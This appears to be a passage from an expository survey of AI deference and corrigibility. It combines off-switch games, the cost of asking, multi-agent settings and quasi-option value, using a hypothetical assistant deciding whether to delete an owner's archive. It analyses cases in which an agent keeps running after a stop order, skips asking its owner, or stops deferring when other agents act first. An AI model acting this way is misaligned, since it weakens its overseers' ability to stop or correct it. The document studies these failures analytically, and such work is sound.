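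If the agent has to learn its scores from data, Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, lies or causes an irreversible effect. The bound depends on the largest error in the total score in any possible situation, not on the average error. With the weights above and a perfect planner, the bound reaches 100 per cent, and so guarantees nothing, once the total can be wrong by about 2.3 points, a small error given that the deference term alone spans 500 points. Larger weights would widen the safety margins, but they would also magnify any error in the scores they multiply.

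For agents that act over many rounds, the theorem applies only if each safety margin exceeds a quantity that grows with how much the agent values later rounds. The margin that protects against irreversible effects is smaller than $\alpha_4$, the lowest of the four safety weights. These inequalities require the agent to value a reward in the next round at less than one-ninth of the same reward now. An agent that discounts the future so steeply hardly plans ahead, so the theorem doesn't cover assistants that pursue long projects.

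The agent must also keep its goals. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever break the rules, although it is feasible to check a limited number of steps. A sign error in the deference score would be as damaging as the one in Carey's game.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also goes beyond uncertainty. Non-Archimedean utilities rank some goals so far above others that no gain in a lower one makes up for a loss in a higher one. This ranking makes deference reliable because the agent stops weighing whether an answer is worth having. Nayebi's assistant waits for permission whenever it can, even when the act is trivial and the owner is busy.

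## When asking costs too much

Unlike Nayebi's assistant, an expected-value maximizer has to weigh the owner's time against what it expects to gain from her answer. In the off-switch game, Δ is what an agent gains by deferring when questions are free. If a question costs $c$ whatever the answer, the agent asks only if

$$E[\pi(U)\,U] - c > \max(E[U],\,0), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \Delta > c$$

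For the archive assistant, whose owner never errs, Δ is 4.0. If reaching her takes more than 4 units of attention and delay, the assistant deletes the archive without asking. When Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, the limit is 0.5. An agent that leans against an act drops the idea without telling anyone if asking takes more than Δ.

Errors in the owner's answers also reduce the benefit of asking. If the channel garbles a fraction ε of the answers, the archive assistant asks only while $c$ is below 4 − 10.6ε. With one answer in ten garbled, the limit falls from 4.0 to 2.9.

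The agent may also lose the chance to act while it waits for an answer. If this happens with probability $q$, asking about the archive is worth 6.6 × (1 − q), which stays above 2.6 until $q$ reaches 61 per cent. For the confident version of Rob, asking is worth 40.5 × (1 − q) and booking is worth 40, so a 1.3 per cent chance of losing the room is enough to make it book.

### A day of two hundred decisions

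Suppose an assistant makes 200 small decisions a day for one person, and each question takes two minutes of her time. Asking about all of them would take her 6 hours and 40 minutes. Suppose also that each act is worth doing on balance, that she never errs, and that the acts differ in how likely she is to object and how much time an unwanted act would cost her:

| Number of acts | Chance that she objects | Cost if she does | Value of asking about one act |
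|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1% | 10 minutes | 0.1 minutes |
| 40 | 2% | 30 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 8 | 5% | 2 hours | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 10% | 40 hours | 240 minutes |

The assistant asks about the last ten acts and performs the other 190 unasked. She spends 20 minutes on the questions and loses an average of 39 minutes to unwanted acts, or about an hour a day in total. If the assistant never asked, she would lose more than nine hours, mostly because of the two most serious acts. The best policy is therefore to ask about one decision in twenty, and it still leads to about two acts a day that she would have refused.

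The assistant applies the rule to its own estimates, which may be wrong. For each of the two most serious acts, the true chance of an objection is 1 in 10, and the assistant would skip the question only if it put that chance below 1 in 1,200. For the eight acts that could waste two hours of her time, it would skip the question if it underestimated the chance by a factor of three. High stakes therefore give some protection against overconfidence, if the assistant recognizes them.

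The table also treats every act as a separate question. If the 150 routine acts all depend on a single preference, such as whether she minds the assistant renaming her files, one answer settles all of them. That answer is worth 15 minutes and takes two to get. An assistant that assesses each act separately never asks, because asking about one act is worth only 0.1 minutes. Similarly, a single question about the hundred archives that belong to one owner is worth up to 400 units. To benefit, the assistant has to notice that its doubts have a common source and remember the answer.

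### What happens after a stop order

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so the robot gives up nothing else by shutting down. Suppose instead that the robot has 100 rounds and two possible acts, $a$ and $b$. Act $a$ is worth −1 each time and $b$ is worth +1, but only the human knows this. Questions are free, and she never makes mistakes. The robot proposes $a$, and she orders it to shut down.

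In a one-round game the robot would obey, because it has learned that $a$ isn't worth doing. With 99 rounds left, shutting down would also give up anything it could gain from $b$. So the robot stays on, does nothing for the rest of the first round, and proposes $b$ in the second. If she approves, the pair earns 99. She can refuse $b$ if it is bad, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance that $b$ is good makes it worthwhile to ignore the order. An agent that accepts every refusal of a particular act may therefore still disobey an order to shut down.

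The human has only one way to refuse, so her stop order could mean "not this act" or "nothing you could do is worth doing". A third reply, "wait", would separate the two meanings by having the robot drop the act but stay on. A rational human would say "wait" if $b$ were good, so the robot could then infer from a stop order that nothing is left to gain and that it has no reason to stay on.

This repair depends on her not making mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks $b$ is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and that when $b$ is good she mistakenly orders a shutdown one time in ten instead of saying "wait". After a stop order, the robot still thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that $b$ is good. Staying on is then worth about 9 units if she judges $b$ correctly when the robot asks, so the robot stays on.

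Her mistakes also become more likely as plans get longer. A robot could ask her to approve a whole plan for the 100 rounds, including how it would respond to each of her replies, but few people can work out where such a plan leads. A robot that expects her to misjudge long plans has more reason to disregard her verdict on them. She could instead approve only plans in which the robot asks before each act. Whether a plan does this is easy to check, and she then judges only one small act at a time. But the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and a household robot would ask before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. Reducing her errors this way therefore means more waiting, and once waiting counts against a plan, the best plan leaves out most of the questions.

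These failures are arguably mild. The robot that ignores the stop order doesn't perform the act she refused, but pauses and proposes something else. A robot that doesn't ask about mugs will still put one down when she tells it to. If deference is a matter of degree, an agent can fall short of the strict definition and still avoid catastrophe. This argument is convincing for the 100-round game, where every act still needs her approval. It is weaker when the robot skips questions to save time, because she never gets to refuse the act, and a later order to stop may come too late. The outcome then depends on whether the robot was right to consider the act minor.

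### Games in which messages have a price

Benavoli and colleagues include the cost of asking in their signalling version of the off-switch game. The human first sends the robot a set of her past choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she preferred, and the robot estimates her tastes from them. The robot then considers a new recipe. It can use that recipe, keep her current one, or defer to her. Each item in a message has a cost to her, and deferring adds one more item. The cost of the earlier items is the same whatever the robot does next, so only the cost of the extra item affects its choice. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot defers if the expected value of deferring exceeds that of the better of its other two options by at least the expected cost of the extra message. This is the rule Δ > c, for a robot that has learned its probabilities from data.

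A robot that is certain of its user's tastes gains nothing by asking, so even the slightest drawback to asking makes it act. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices, and a robot that kept only its best estimate of the user's tastes never deferred.

They conclude that with costly messages a certain robot will always disable the off switch. Their calculation supports only the narrower claim that such a robot won't ask. Their model doesn't let the robot act without asking while leaving the switch within the human's reach, which an assistant may do to save its owner a two-minute question.

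Setting a penalty for each message is hard because choices between recipes reveal which one she prefers but not how much she values her time relative to them. Benavoli and colleagues set the penalty to a fixed fraction of the size of her current recipe's value, which makes it depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 100 to the value of every recipe would change none of her choices, but it would raise the penalty if the values were positive to begin with. To learn how much a question burdens her, the robot needs evidence of how she trades her time against the things it is deciding about.

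Benavoli and colleagues advise a human who values the off switch not to penalize messages. An assistant designed strictly by this advice would take up 400 minutes of its owner's day, since its messages use her time even if it doesn't count that time. A designer could reasonably lower the penalty for messages about serious acts, but the assistant would then need to know which acts are serious.

The sequel, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, adds that an agent may also ask too much. It compares strategies for choosing what to propose. A "natural" strategy proposes the act with the largest expected improvement. A "corporate" strategy proposes whatever the human is most likely to accept. It notes that companies that charge per use profit from frequent exchanges. Suppose Alice's current hotel is worth 10 to her and Rob knows of thirty others,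 worth 11, 12 and so on up to 40. With the natural strategy, Rob proposes the best one at once. With the corporate strategy, he might propose all thirty, one at a time from worst to best, because Alice would accept each improvement. If each question takes away one unit of value, thirty questions would use up the entire gain.

### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the trade-off to many steps and penalize human oversight as well as asking. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a control layer. At each step the agent proposes an act, and the layer chooses between "play" (go ahead) and "ask". The human simultaneously chooses between "trust" and "oversee". She can correct the act only if the layer asks and she oversees. Both sides receive the same score, which subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe act and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

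In one of their experiments, the penalty is 50 and the two costs are 0.1 each. Taking a single step by itself, oversight is worthwhile once the chance of an unsafe act exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4 per cent. If the agent is certain to do something unsafe unless she corrects it, the scores for that step are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

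Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, some safe pair minimizes oversight costs, and neither side can improve on it by a change that preserves safety. But as the table shows, the agent and the human can still get stuck at −50 when −0.2 is available. If the agent plays and the human trusts, neither can gain by changing alone, because asking only helps if she is looking, and looking only helps if the agent asks.

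Under another of their theorems, the human does not lose if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing. The proof assumes that any change in one side's policy alters that side's value by exactly as much as it alters a function common to both, and that the rest of the human's value does not fall when the agent stops asking. The agent's gain then raises the common function, which raises the human's value by at least as much. With identical scores, both assumptions hold automatically, and the theorem is nearly a restatement of them. The second assumption fails for a person who benefits from the questions themselves, perhaps because they keep her informed about what the agent is doing.

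In the experiments, the two sides found the good outcome. In one experiment, the agent learned a route on a grid before the researchers put lava across it. The simulated human knew nothing about the destination and could only replace the agent's move with a random safe one. During training, unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the rates at which the agent asked and the human looked each fell from about half of all steps to 28 per cent. Starting at one half probably helped, because the agent often asked when the human was looking.

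The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles email, payments or smart locks. In one, a user asks it to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model, one as the assistant's control layer and one as the human. On scenarios held back from training, the assistant asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones.

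This is close to the pattern recommended in the 200-decision example, but uncertainty about the objective plays no part in it. The layer learned to ask because the researchers had marked the risky steps and attached penalties to them. The "human" was a language model that learned alongside the assistant, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to later work. The experiment shows that a model can learn when asking is worthwhile if someone specifies the penalties. Russell's proposal was a response to the difficulty of specifying them.

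### Cheaper sources than the person

An agent may also get the information from another source. *The Veto Variable* gave this as a reason to bypass the human, and the cost rule shows when that reason applies. Suppose asking the owner costs the archive assistant 1 unit and searching her letters costs 0.1. If she treasures the records, the letters show it nine times in ten, and they never suggest it falsely.

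Asking her is worth 6.6 − 1 = 5.6. Searching the letters, and deleting the archive if they reveal nothing, is worth 6.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 6.1, where 0.4 is the 1 per cent chance of a harmful deletion times the resulting loss of 40. After an unsuccessful search, a question would be worth only 0.44, less than the 1 subtracted for asking, so the assistant deletes the archive without asking.

By the assistant's estimates, the owner is better off because she doesn't have to spend time answering. But the result depends heavily on how informative the letters are. If they would reveal her attachment only half the time, searching and then deleting is worth 4.5, and the assistant should have asked. An assistant that trusts the letters too much therefore deletes more treasured archives than it expects to. The owner doesn't find out there was a decision to make, so she can't point out a consideration missing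 from all of the assistant's candidate objectives.

An assistant that has read years of its user's email is less uncertain about what the user wants than one that has just started working for them. By the Gaussian threshold, it may therefore defer less, even if both would obey a perfectly reliable answer.

### When other agents may act first

The last hotel room may go to someone else while Rob waits for Alice's answer. In the version where Alice's value lies between −40 and 60, asking is worth 18 × (1 − q), where q is the chance of losing the room, so Rob asks as long as q is below 44 per cent. If other guests' assistants book without asking, q rises, and some assistants that would have asked will now book at once, which raises q further for the rest. Competition for rooms can therefore make waiting harmful even if interrupting people does no harm.

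Agrawal and colleagues found that agents can stop deferring even when nobody else can take the opportunity and questions are free. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can approve or stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for both beliefs. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The manager is noisily rational with β = 1.

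If the other agent has shut down, each agent prefers to wait for the manager, by 0.49 to 0.48. With both active, the expected values, as each agent estimates them, are:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first number in each cell is agent 1's estimate and the second is agent 2's. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did. But agent 1 does better by launching, whether agent 2 launches or waits, because if agent 1 waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. Each ends up with less, by its own estimate, than if both had waited.

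In this example, each agent on its own gains less than 0.01 by waiting, so even a small penalty for asking would stop both from asking. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure for many other ways of combining the two values. They also prove that agents that would defer on their own still defer in a group of any size if the total value is the sum of the separate values, because what the other agents do then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options and can't change which is best. A small departure from a simple sum is enough to break this result. With the same spread and the same β, an agent whose act has a mean value of 0.4 will wait on its own, because the threshold is 0.5. If the two acts together bring an extra 0.15, the agent's act is worth 0.55 on average once the other agent has acted, and the agent no longer waits.

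An agent that is uncertain about its objective can become more willing to ask a human as the human becomes less reliable. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) find this for some beliefs in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, which models two agents that can each choose between two acts or let a human choose for them. The agents are unsure whether their interests agree, or conflict as they do in rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends entirely on the opponent's. Dable-Heath and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and treat it as an effect of the interaction between the agents.

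In both models, the agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that an agent that moved first might be able to show the other that it was willing to wait, though they do not analyze this. They also suggest that designers arrange tasks so that the values are approximately additive. In the advertising example, giving each campaign its own budget would do this, and both agents would then wait for the manager.

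## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting to learn

If Rob waits for Alice's answer, it may lose the chance to book the room. The archive assistant, however, can keep the archive today and still delete it tomorrow, but it can't undo a deletion. In 1974, environmental economists began to calculate the value of keeping such a choice open.

### Wild land and a ring road

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that its managers can either develop or preserve. The managers know roughly what development would bring, but much less about the value of the land in its natural state, where a plant might, for example, have medical uses. They could find out through research in a few years, but if they had already developed the tract, they could not turn it back into wilderness. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions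 under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem, a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests.

Planners who compare costs and benefits commonly replace each uncertain quantity with its expected value and go ahead if the total is positive. Henry proved that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even when the planner is risk-neutral and so maximizes expected value. An agent that acts on its mean objective makes the same replacement, so it has the same bias whenever it could have learned more about its objective before acting.

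### The two-period model

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, models the problem in two periods. In the first period, the decision-maker either develops the land or preserves it. If she preserves it, she faces the same choice in the second period, but development is permanent.

To keep the formulas short, count everything relative to leaving the land wild in both periods, which is then worth 0. Let $b$ be what she gains in the first period by developing at once. Let $Z$ be what the developed land is worth from the second period on, which may be negative. She knows $b$ but not $Z$. Developing at once is worth

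$$V(1) = b + E[Z]$$

The value of preserving the land for now depends on whether she will find out what $Z$ is before she chooses again. If she won't, she will develop in the second period only if $Z$ is positive on average. If she will, she can develop in exactly the cases where $Z$ is positive. The two values, with $p$ for mere postponement and $l$ for learning, are

$$V_p(0) = \max(E[Z],\,0) \qquad V_l(0) = E[\max(Z,\,0)]$$

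A decision-maker who ignores learning develops at once if $V(1)$ is greater than $V_p(0)$. One who expects to learn does so if $V(1)$ is greater than $V_l(0)$. Since $\max(Z,0) - Z$ equals $\max(-Z,0)$, these conditions simplify to

$$\text{ignoring learning: } b > \max(-E[Z],\,0) \qquad \text{expecting to learn: } b > E[\max(-Z,\,0)]$$

Whatever $Z$ turns out to be, $\max(-Z,0)$ is at least $-Z$ and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least $-E[Z]$ and at least 0, so someone who expects to learn requires at least as much from immediate development as someone who does not. She requires strictly more if $Z$ has some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative.

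The higher threshold is the expected loss in the cases where she would want to reverse the development and couldn't, and the gain from developing early has to cover that loss. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove the result with Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average) and stress that it doesn't depend on risk aversion. The result does depend on her learning the same thing whether or not she develops. If only development could reveal $Z$, she would have a reason to develop some of the land early.

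Waiting in this model is different from deciding to preserve the land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest whose preservation is worth 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Developing it after a wait is worth 140 in either case. If the two possibilities are equally likely, committing to preserve the forest forever is worth 190, while waiting is worth 230 because the managers can still develop the forest if it proves to be worth little. Committing never to act therefore loses the benefit of learning, just as acting at once does.

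### Quasi-option value and the archive

Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of preserving land when one may learn more about it "quasi-option value". In Traeger's notation it is the difference between the two values of not developing yet:

$$QOV = V_l(0) - V_p(0) = E[\max(Z,0)] - \max(E[Z],\,0)$$

This is the value of learning given that the choice stays open. Replacing $Z$ with the act's value $U$ gives Δ, the incentive to defer in the off-switch game when the human never errs.

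For the archive, let the two periods be today and tomorrow. Deleting the archive today rather than tomorrow saves a day of clutter, worth 1 whichever objective the owner has. As before, deletion is then worth +10, +2 or −40, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the assistant will learn overnight which of these is right.

| Policy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete today | 1 + 2.6 | 3.6 |
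| Wait, learn nothing, decide tomorrow | max(2.6, 0) | 2.6 |
| Wait, learn, decide tomorrow | 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 | 6.6 |
| Never delete | | 0 |

The quasi-option value is 6.6 − 2.6 = 4.0. The net gain from waiting is smaller, 6.6 − 3.6 = 3.0, because waiting gives up the day without clutter.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the corresponding rule for firms, which is to invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here waiting loses 1 and the information is worth 4, so the assistant should wait. When an agent leans towards acting, this is the rule Δ > c for costly questions, where c is the gain lost by not acting early.

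### A tax on acting early

Quasi-option value can also correct the choices of someone who ignores learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a "shadow tax" on development, which is included in the calculation but never actually collected. An assistant that ignores learning values deleting today at 3.6 and waiting at 2.6, so it deletes. A tax of 4.0 lowers the value of deleting today to −0.4. The assistant then waits, and its two options differ by 3.0, the true net gain from waiting.

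The tax works for any $b$ because it equals the difference between the two thresholds in the proof. If the gain from deleting today were 5, deletion would be worth 7.6 before the tax and 3.6 after it. The assistant would correctly delete, because the pre-tax value of 7.6 exceeds the 6.6 from waiting and learning.

If a designer keeps an agent's mean objective and adds a penalty for irreversible acts, the right penalty differs from act to act, even when the means are the same. Deleting the second archive, where the possible harm is 634, also has a mean value of 2.6, but its quasi-option value is 63.4. To set the penalty, the designer has to know the whole distribution and what the agent will learn, and with that information she could work out the best decision directly.

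For this reason Fisher and Hanemann agree with the economist A. M. Freeman that quasi-option value results from a correct analysis and can't be an input to it. Adding it to an analysis that already allows for learning would count it twice. Suppose an assistant correctly values waiting at 6.6, the gain from deleting today is 5, and its designer also imposes the tax. The assistant compares 3.6 with 6.6 and waits, which loses 1.0 on average. The OECD chapter quotes a textbook in which Freeman and colleagues say that someone who already plans for what she will learn doesn't need to calculate quasi-option value.

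### Deleting part of an archive

In Arrow and Fisher's model, development is all or nothing, and so far the assistant has likewise had to keep the whole archive or delete all of it. Graham-Tomasi's *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (1985) extends the argument to decisions about how much to develop.

Suppose the assistant can delete any share $q$ of an archive today, and add to that share tomorrow. The owner is equally likely to want tidiness or to value the records. In each period, a deleted share $q$ is worth $80q - 50q^2$ if she wants tidiness and $-50q^2$ if she values the records. On average it is worth $40q - 50q^2$, which is highest at $q = 0.4$. An assistant that will learn nothing more about her preference deletes 40 per cent today and no more tomorrow.

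If the assistant will learn her wishes overnight, it can raise the share to 80 per cent tomorrow if she wants tidiness, however much it deleted today. If she values the records, it can't bring back what it deleted, so she loses $50q^2$ a second time. There is an even chance of that, so today's share should maximize

$$40q - 50q^2 - \tfrac12 \times 50q^2 = 40q - 75q^2$$

The maximum is at $q = 4/15$, or about 27 per cent. The assistant still deletes some of the archive at once, but less than it would if it expected to learn nothing.

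Graham-Tomasi's general proof is by contradiction. Suppose the prospect of learning made it best to develop more land today than would be chosen without regard to learning. The smaller amount would be better today and leave at least as many options for tomorrow, so it would be better overall, which contradicts the supposition. The proof assumes that the land yields the same benefits in each period and that learning doesn't depend on development. Hanemann found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about quasi-option value itself change when development is a matter of degree.

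The tax no longer equals the quasi-option value. In the example, a tax of 13.3 for deleting everything, charged in proportion to the share deleted, would lead an assistant that ignored learning to delete 27 per cent of the archive. The value of learning, if the assistant deletes nothing today, is 8. Graham-Tomasi proposes calling the charge that corrects the decision a "quasi-option tax" and keeping "quasi-option value" for the gain from learning.

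### Other meanings of option value

Economists use similar names for quantities that have little to do with learning. Burton Weisbrod introduced "option value" in 1964 as the extra value, above the expected benefit, that people place on keeping a good available when they don't know whether they will want it. Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that later research traced this extra value to risk aversion.

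Suppose there is an even chance that the archive's owner will need her records next year, and that replacing them would then cost her $100. Her expected loss from deletion is $50. If she is risk-averse, she might pay $60 today to keep the records safe. The extra $10 is an option value in Weisbrod's sense, and it resembles an insurance premium. It doesn't depend on her learning anything before she decides, and a risk-neutral owner wouldn't pay it. According to the OECD chapter, it can be negative for some preferences.

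A sufficiently risk-averse assistant may therefore keep the archive even if nobody will ever tell it more. The risk-neutral assistant waits only because it expects to learn. A designer who sees an assistant hold back can't tell why from that alone, but the difference matters once the owner becomes unreachable, because the risk-neutral assistant then has no reason to wait.

The other relative is the real-option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in their 1994 book on investment. They compare an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, without the obligation, to buy something at a set price. Investing uses up the option, so its value is part of the cost of investing. Traeger defines their option value as the best a decision-maker can do if she may act now or later, minus the best she can do if it is now or never. For the archive, that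 is

$$\max(3.6,\,6.6) - \max(3.6,\,0) = 3.0$$

Traeger distinguishes quasi-option value, which measures what learning adds once one has postponed the choice, from the Dixit–Pindyck value, which measures what postponing adds when one expects to learn. For the archive, the quasi-option value is 4.0 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 3.0.

They differ partly because postponement can be worth something without any learning. The assistant could still delete the archive tomorrow on its present beliefs, for a gain of 2.6. Traeger calls this the simple option value. The archive's net present value, which is the expected value of deleting today compared with never deleting, is 3.6. The assistant should wait if

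$$\text{quasi-option value} + \text{simple option value} > \text{net present value}$$

that is, 4.0 + 2.6 > 3.6. The simple option value is easy to forget. If the gain from deleting today were 2 instead of 1, the net present value would be 4.6, more than the quasi-option value of 4.0. Someone who compared only these two numbers would delete at once, although waiting is still worth 6.6.

In 2000 Anthony Fisher, Arrow's co-author, mistakenly claimed that the two measures were equivalent. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2003) found flaws in his proof and split the Dixit–Pindyck value into a part from learning and a part from postponement alone. For the archive, learning contributes +4.0 and postponement −1.0.

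Traeger's example is an investment that costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with even odds. Investing now is worth 1 on average. An investor who waits one period learns the payoff first and invests only if it is 4, so she gains 3 half the time. If a gain next period is worth a fraction $d$ of the same gain now, waiting is worth $1.5d$, so waiting is better only if $d$ is more than two-thirds. At $d = 0.9$, the quasi-option value is 0.45 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0.35. At $d = 0.6$, she should invest at once. The quasi-option value is still 0.3, because she would learn something useful if she waited, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0, because investing now is worth more than waiting.

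### Positive quasi-option value with a loss from waiting

Freeman claimed in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann showed that he had mistaken the net benefit of preserving, $V_l(0) - V(1)$, for the quasi-option value. When learning doesn't depend on development, the quasi-option value can't be negative, by Good's theorem on free information. The net benefit can be, because it also counts what one gives up by not developing now.

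| Gain from deleting today | Value of deleting today | Value of waiting and learning | Quasi-option value | Net benefit of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 4.0 | +3.0 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

In the last row, the assistant should delete the records at once, even though deletion is irreversible, there is a one in ten chance that the owner treasures them, and the assistant would learn her wishes if it waited overnight. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an act, which one then weighs against the costs in the usual way.

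How often quasi-option value changes real decisions is an empirical question. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) estimate quasi-option value for a mountain habitat in Mexico where researchers had found a perennial wild relative of corn. Using a mix of real and hypothetical figures, they assume a 25 per cent chance that preserving the habitat leads to a better corn crop and a 90 per cent chance that developing it brings some benefit. The expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from development and $0.8 billion from preservation, and the quasi-option value is $0.33 billion. Immediate development is therefore justified only if current benefits favor it by more than $0.33 billion, whereas a planner who ignored learning would develop if current benefits favored it at all. A decision-maker can thus expect to develop the land eventually and still be right to wait.

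The OECD chapter reports few other estimates. A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that quasi-option value justified some additional conservation but mattered much less than correctly valuing the forests' ordinary benefits, such as those to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake, by contrast, the price of giving up a year's chance to learn was more than three-quarters of what they would pay on average. With so few studies, the chapter draws no general conclusion about the size of quasi-option value.

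### When uncertainty produces waiting

The archive assistant is equally uncertain in the four cases below. They differ in whether it will learn the owner's wishes overnight and whether it can restore the archive tomorrow at no cost. Assume the owner won't mind being without the records for one day.

| | Learns overnight | Learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion is final | Delete today 3.6, wait 6.6 | Delete today 3.6, wait 2.6 |
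| Deletion can be undone | Delete today 7.6, wait 6.6 | Delete today 3.6, wait 2.6 |

Waiting is better only when deletion is final and the assistant expects to learn. If the assistant can restore the archive, its best choice is to delete today, which clears the clutter a day sooner, and restore the records if the owner turns out to treasure them. If it will learn nothing, waiting only postpones the same decision, so it deletes today whether or not deletion is final.

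Between these extremes, the model makes "cannot be undone at acceptable cost" precise. If restoring the archive costs $r$, deleting today is worth $1 + 6.6 - 0.1r$, because the assistant has a one in ten chance of having to restore it. Deleting today is therefore better than waiting if $r$ is below 10. Graham-Tomasi's 1993 survey similarly describes one position as more flexible than another if more positions are within reach from it at any given cost. A designer who keeps $r$ small, for example with backups, removes most of the harm that waiting would prevent, so the assistant can act without waiting.

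The assistant may also be unsure whether it will learn anything. If it will know the owner's wishes by tomorrow with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise has to act on its present beliefs, waiting is worth $2.6 + 4\lambda$. This exceeds the 3.6 from deleting now only if $\lambda$ is above 25 per cent. The assistant decides using its own estimate of $\lambda$, so if it thinks the chance of a reply is 20 per cent, it deletes the archive even if the owner is certain to reply overnight.

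For the second archive, waiting is worth $2.6 + 63.4\lambda$, so the assistant waits if it sees at least a 1.6 per cent chance of learning. A wider spread of candidate objectives makes it more cautious, but only by multiplying the value of what it expects to learn, so if $\lambda$ is 0, it deletes both archives today.

Fisher and Hanemann also point out that information about the value of wild land seldom arrives by itself. Someone usually has to do the research, which is worthwhile only if the loss from doing it is smaller than the difference between the best the decision-maker can do with the results and the best she can do without them. For the archive, this limit is 6.6 − 3.6 = 3.0. It is lower than the quasi-option value of 4.0 because an assistant that couldn't learn anything would delete today instead of waiting. Writing to the owner might reduce the value of waiting by 0.5, to 6.1.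 An agent that postpones an irreversible act without trying to find out more gives up value to keep a choice open that it will make no better later. If the assistant postpones the deletion without writing to the owner or looking for other evidence, it ends up with 2.6 instead of the 3.6 it could have had by deleting at once.

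## When irreversibility does not favour waiting

In the two-period model, the archive assistant has reason to wait overnight because it will learn the owner's wishes without deleting anything and can still delete the archive tomorrow. If the chance that she answers, λ, is below 25 per cent, the assistant should delete today. Waiting can also be the wrong choice when the assistant can learn only by acting, or when delay destroys something too. If the assistant can choose how much to delete, the prospect of learning can even increase the amount it should delete at once.

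### Learning that comes only from acting

The deeper a company drills, the more likely it is to find out whether land holds oil. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) uses this example to explain why a decision-maker may have to use up part of a resource to learn what the rest is worth. *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2011) adds the example of a holiday village on unspoiled land. The more the developer builds, the sooner it becomes clear whether tourists will come and how much local people mind.

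Suppose the archive's owner never answers letters, but would complain or say thank you if she noticed that files were missing. Freeman assumed in 1984 that any development, however small, reveals everything. If that held here, the assistant should delete one file in a thousand and see how she reacts. Doing so is worth just under 6.6, compared with 3.6 for deleting everything today and 2.6 for waiting and learning nothing.

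In practice she might not notice one missing file, so Attanasi and Montesano let the chance of learning rise with the amount developed. Let $q$ be the share of the archive that the assistant deletes today, and let the chance that it learns her wishes by tomorrow be $\lambda + q/2$. Its plan is then worth

$$3.6\,q + (1-q)\big[2.6 + 4(\lambda + q/2)\big]$$

The first term is the value of the files it deletes today. The second is the value of the files it keeps, which are worth 2.6 per archive without information and 6.6 with it. The sum is highest at $q = 3/4 - \lambda$.

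| Chance that she answers anyway (λ) | Best plan if deleting reveals nothing | Best plan if deleting is informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Delete everything, 3.6 | Delete 75%, 3.73 |
| 20% | Delete everything, 3.6 | Delete 55%, 4.01 |
| 50% | Wait, 4.6 | Delete 25%, 4.73 |

Attanasi and Montesano call the extra value of being able to learn this way the testing value. It is never negative, but its effect on the archive depends on what the assistant would otherwise do. At λ = 20 per cent, the assistant would otherwise delete everything, so the test saves 45 per cent of the archive for now. At 50 per cent it would otherwise wait, so the test destroys a quarter of the archive. Learning by developing can thus lead to more preservation, which Attanasi and Montesano call counterintuitive. This happens when preserving everything means giving up a lot in the short run.

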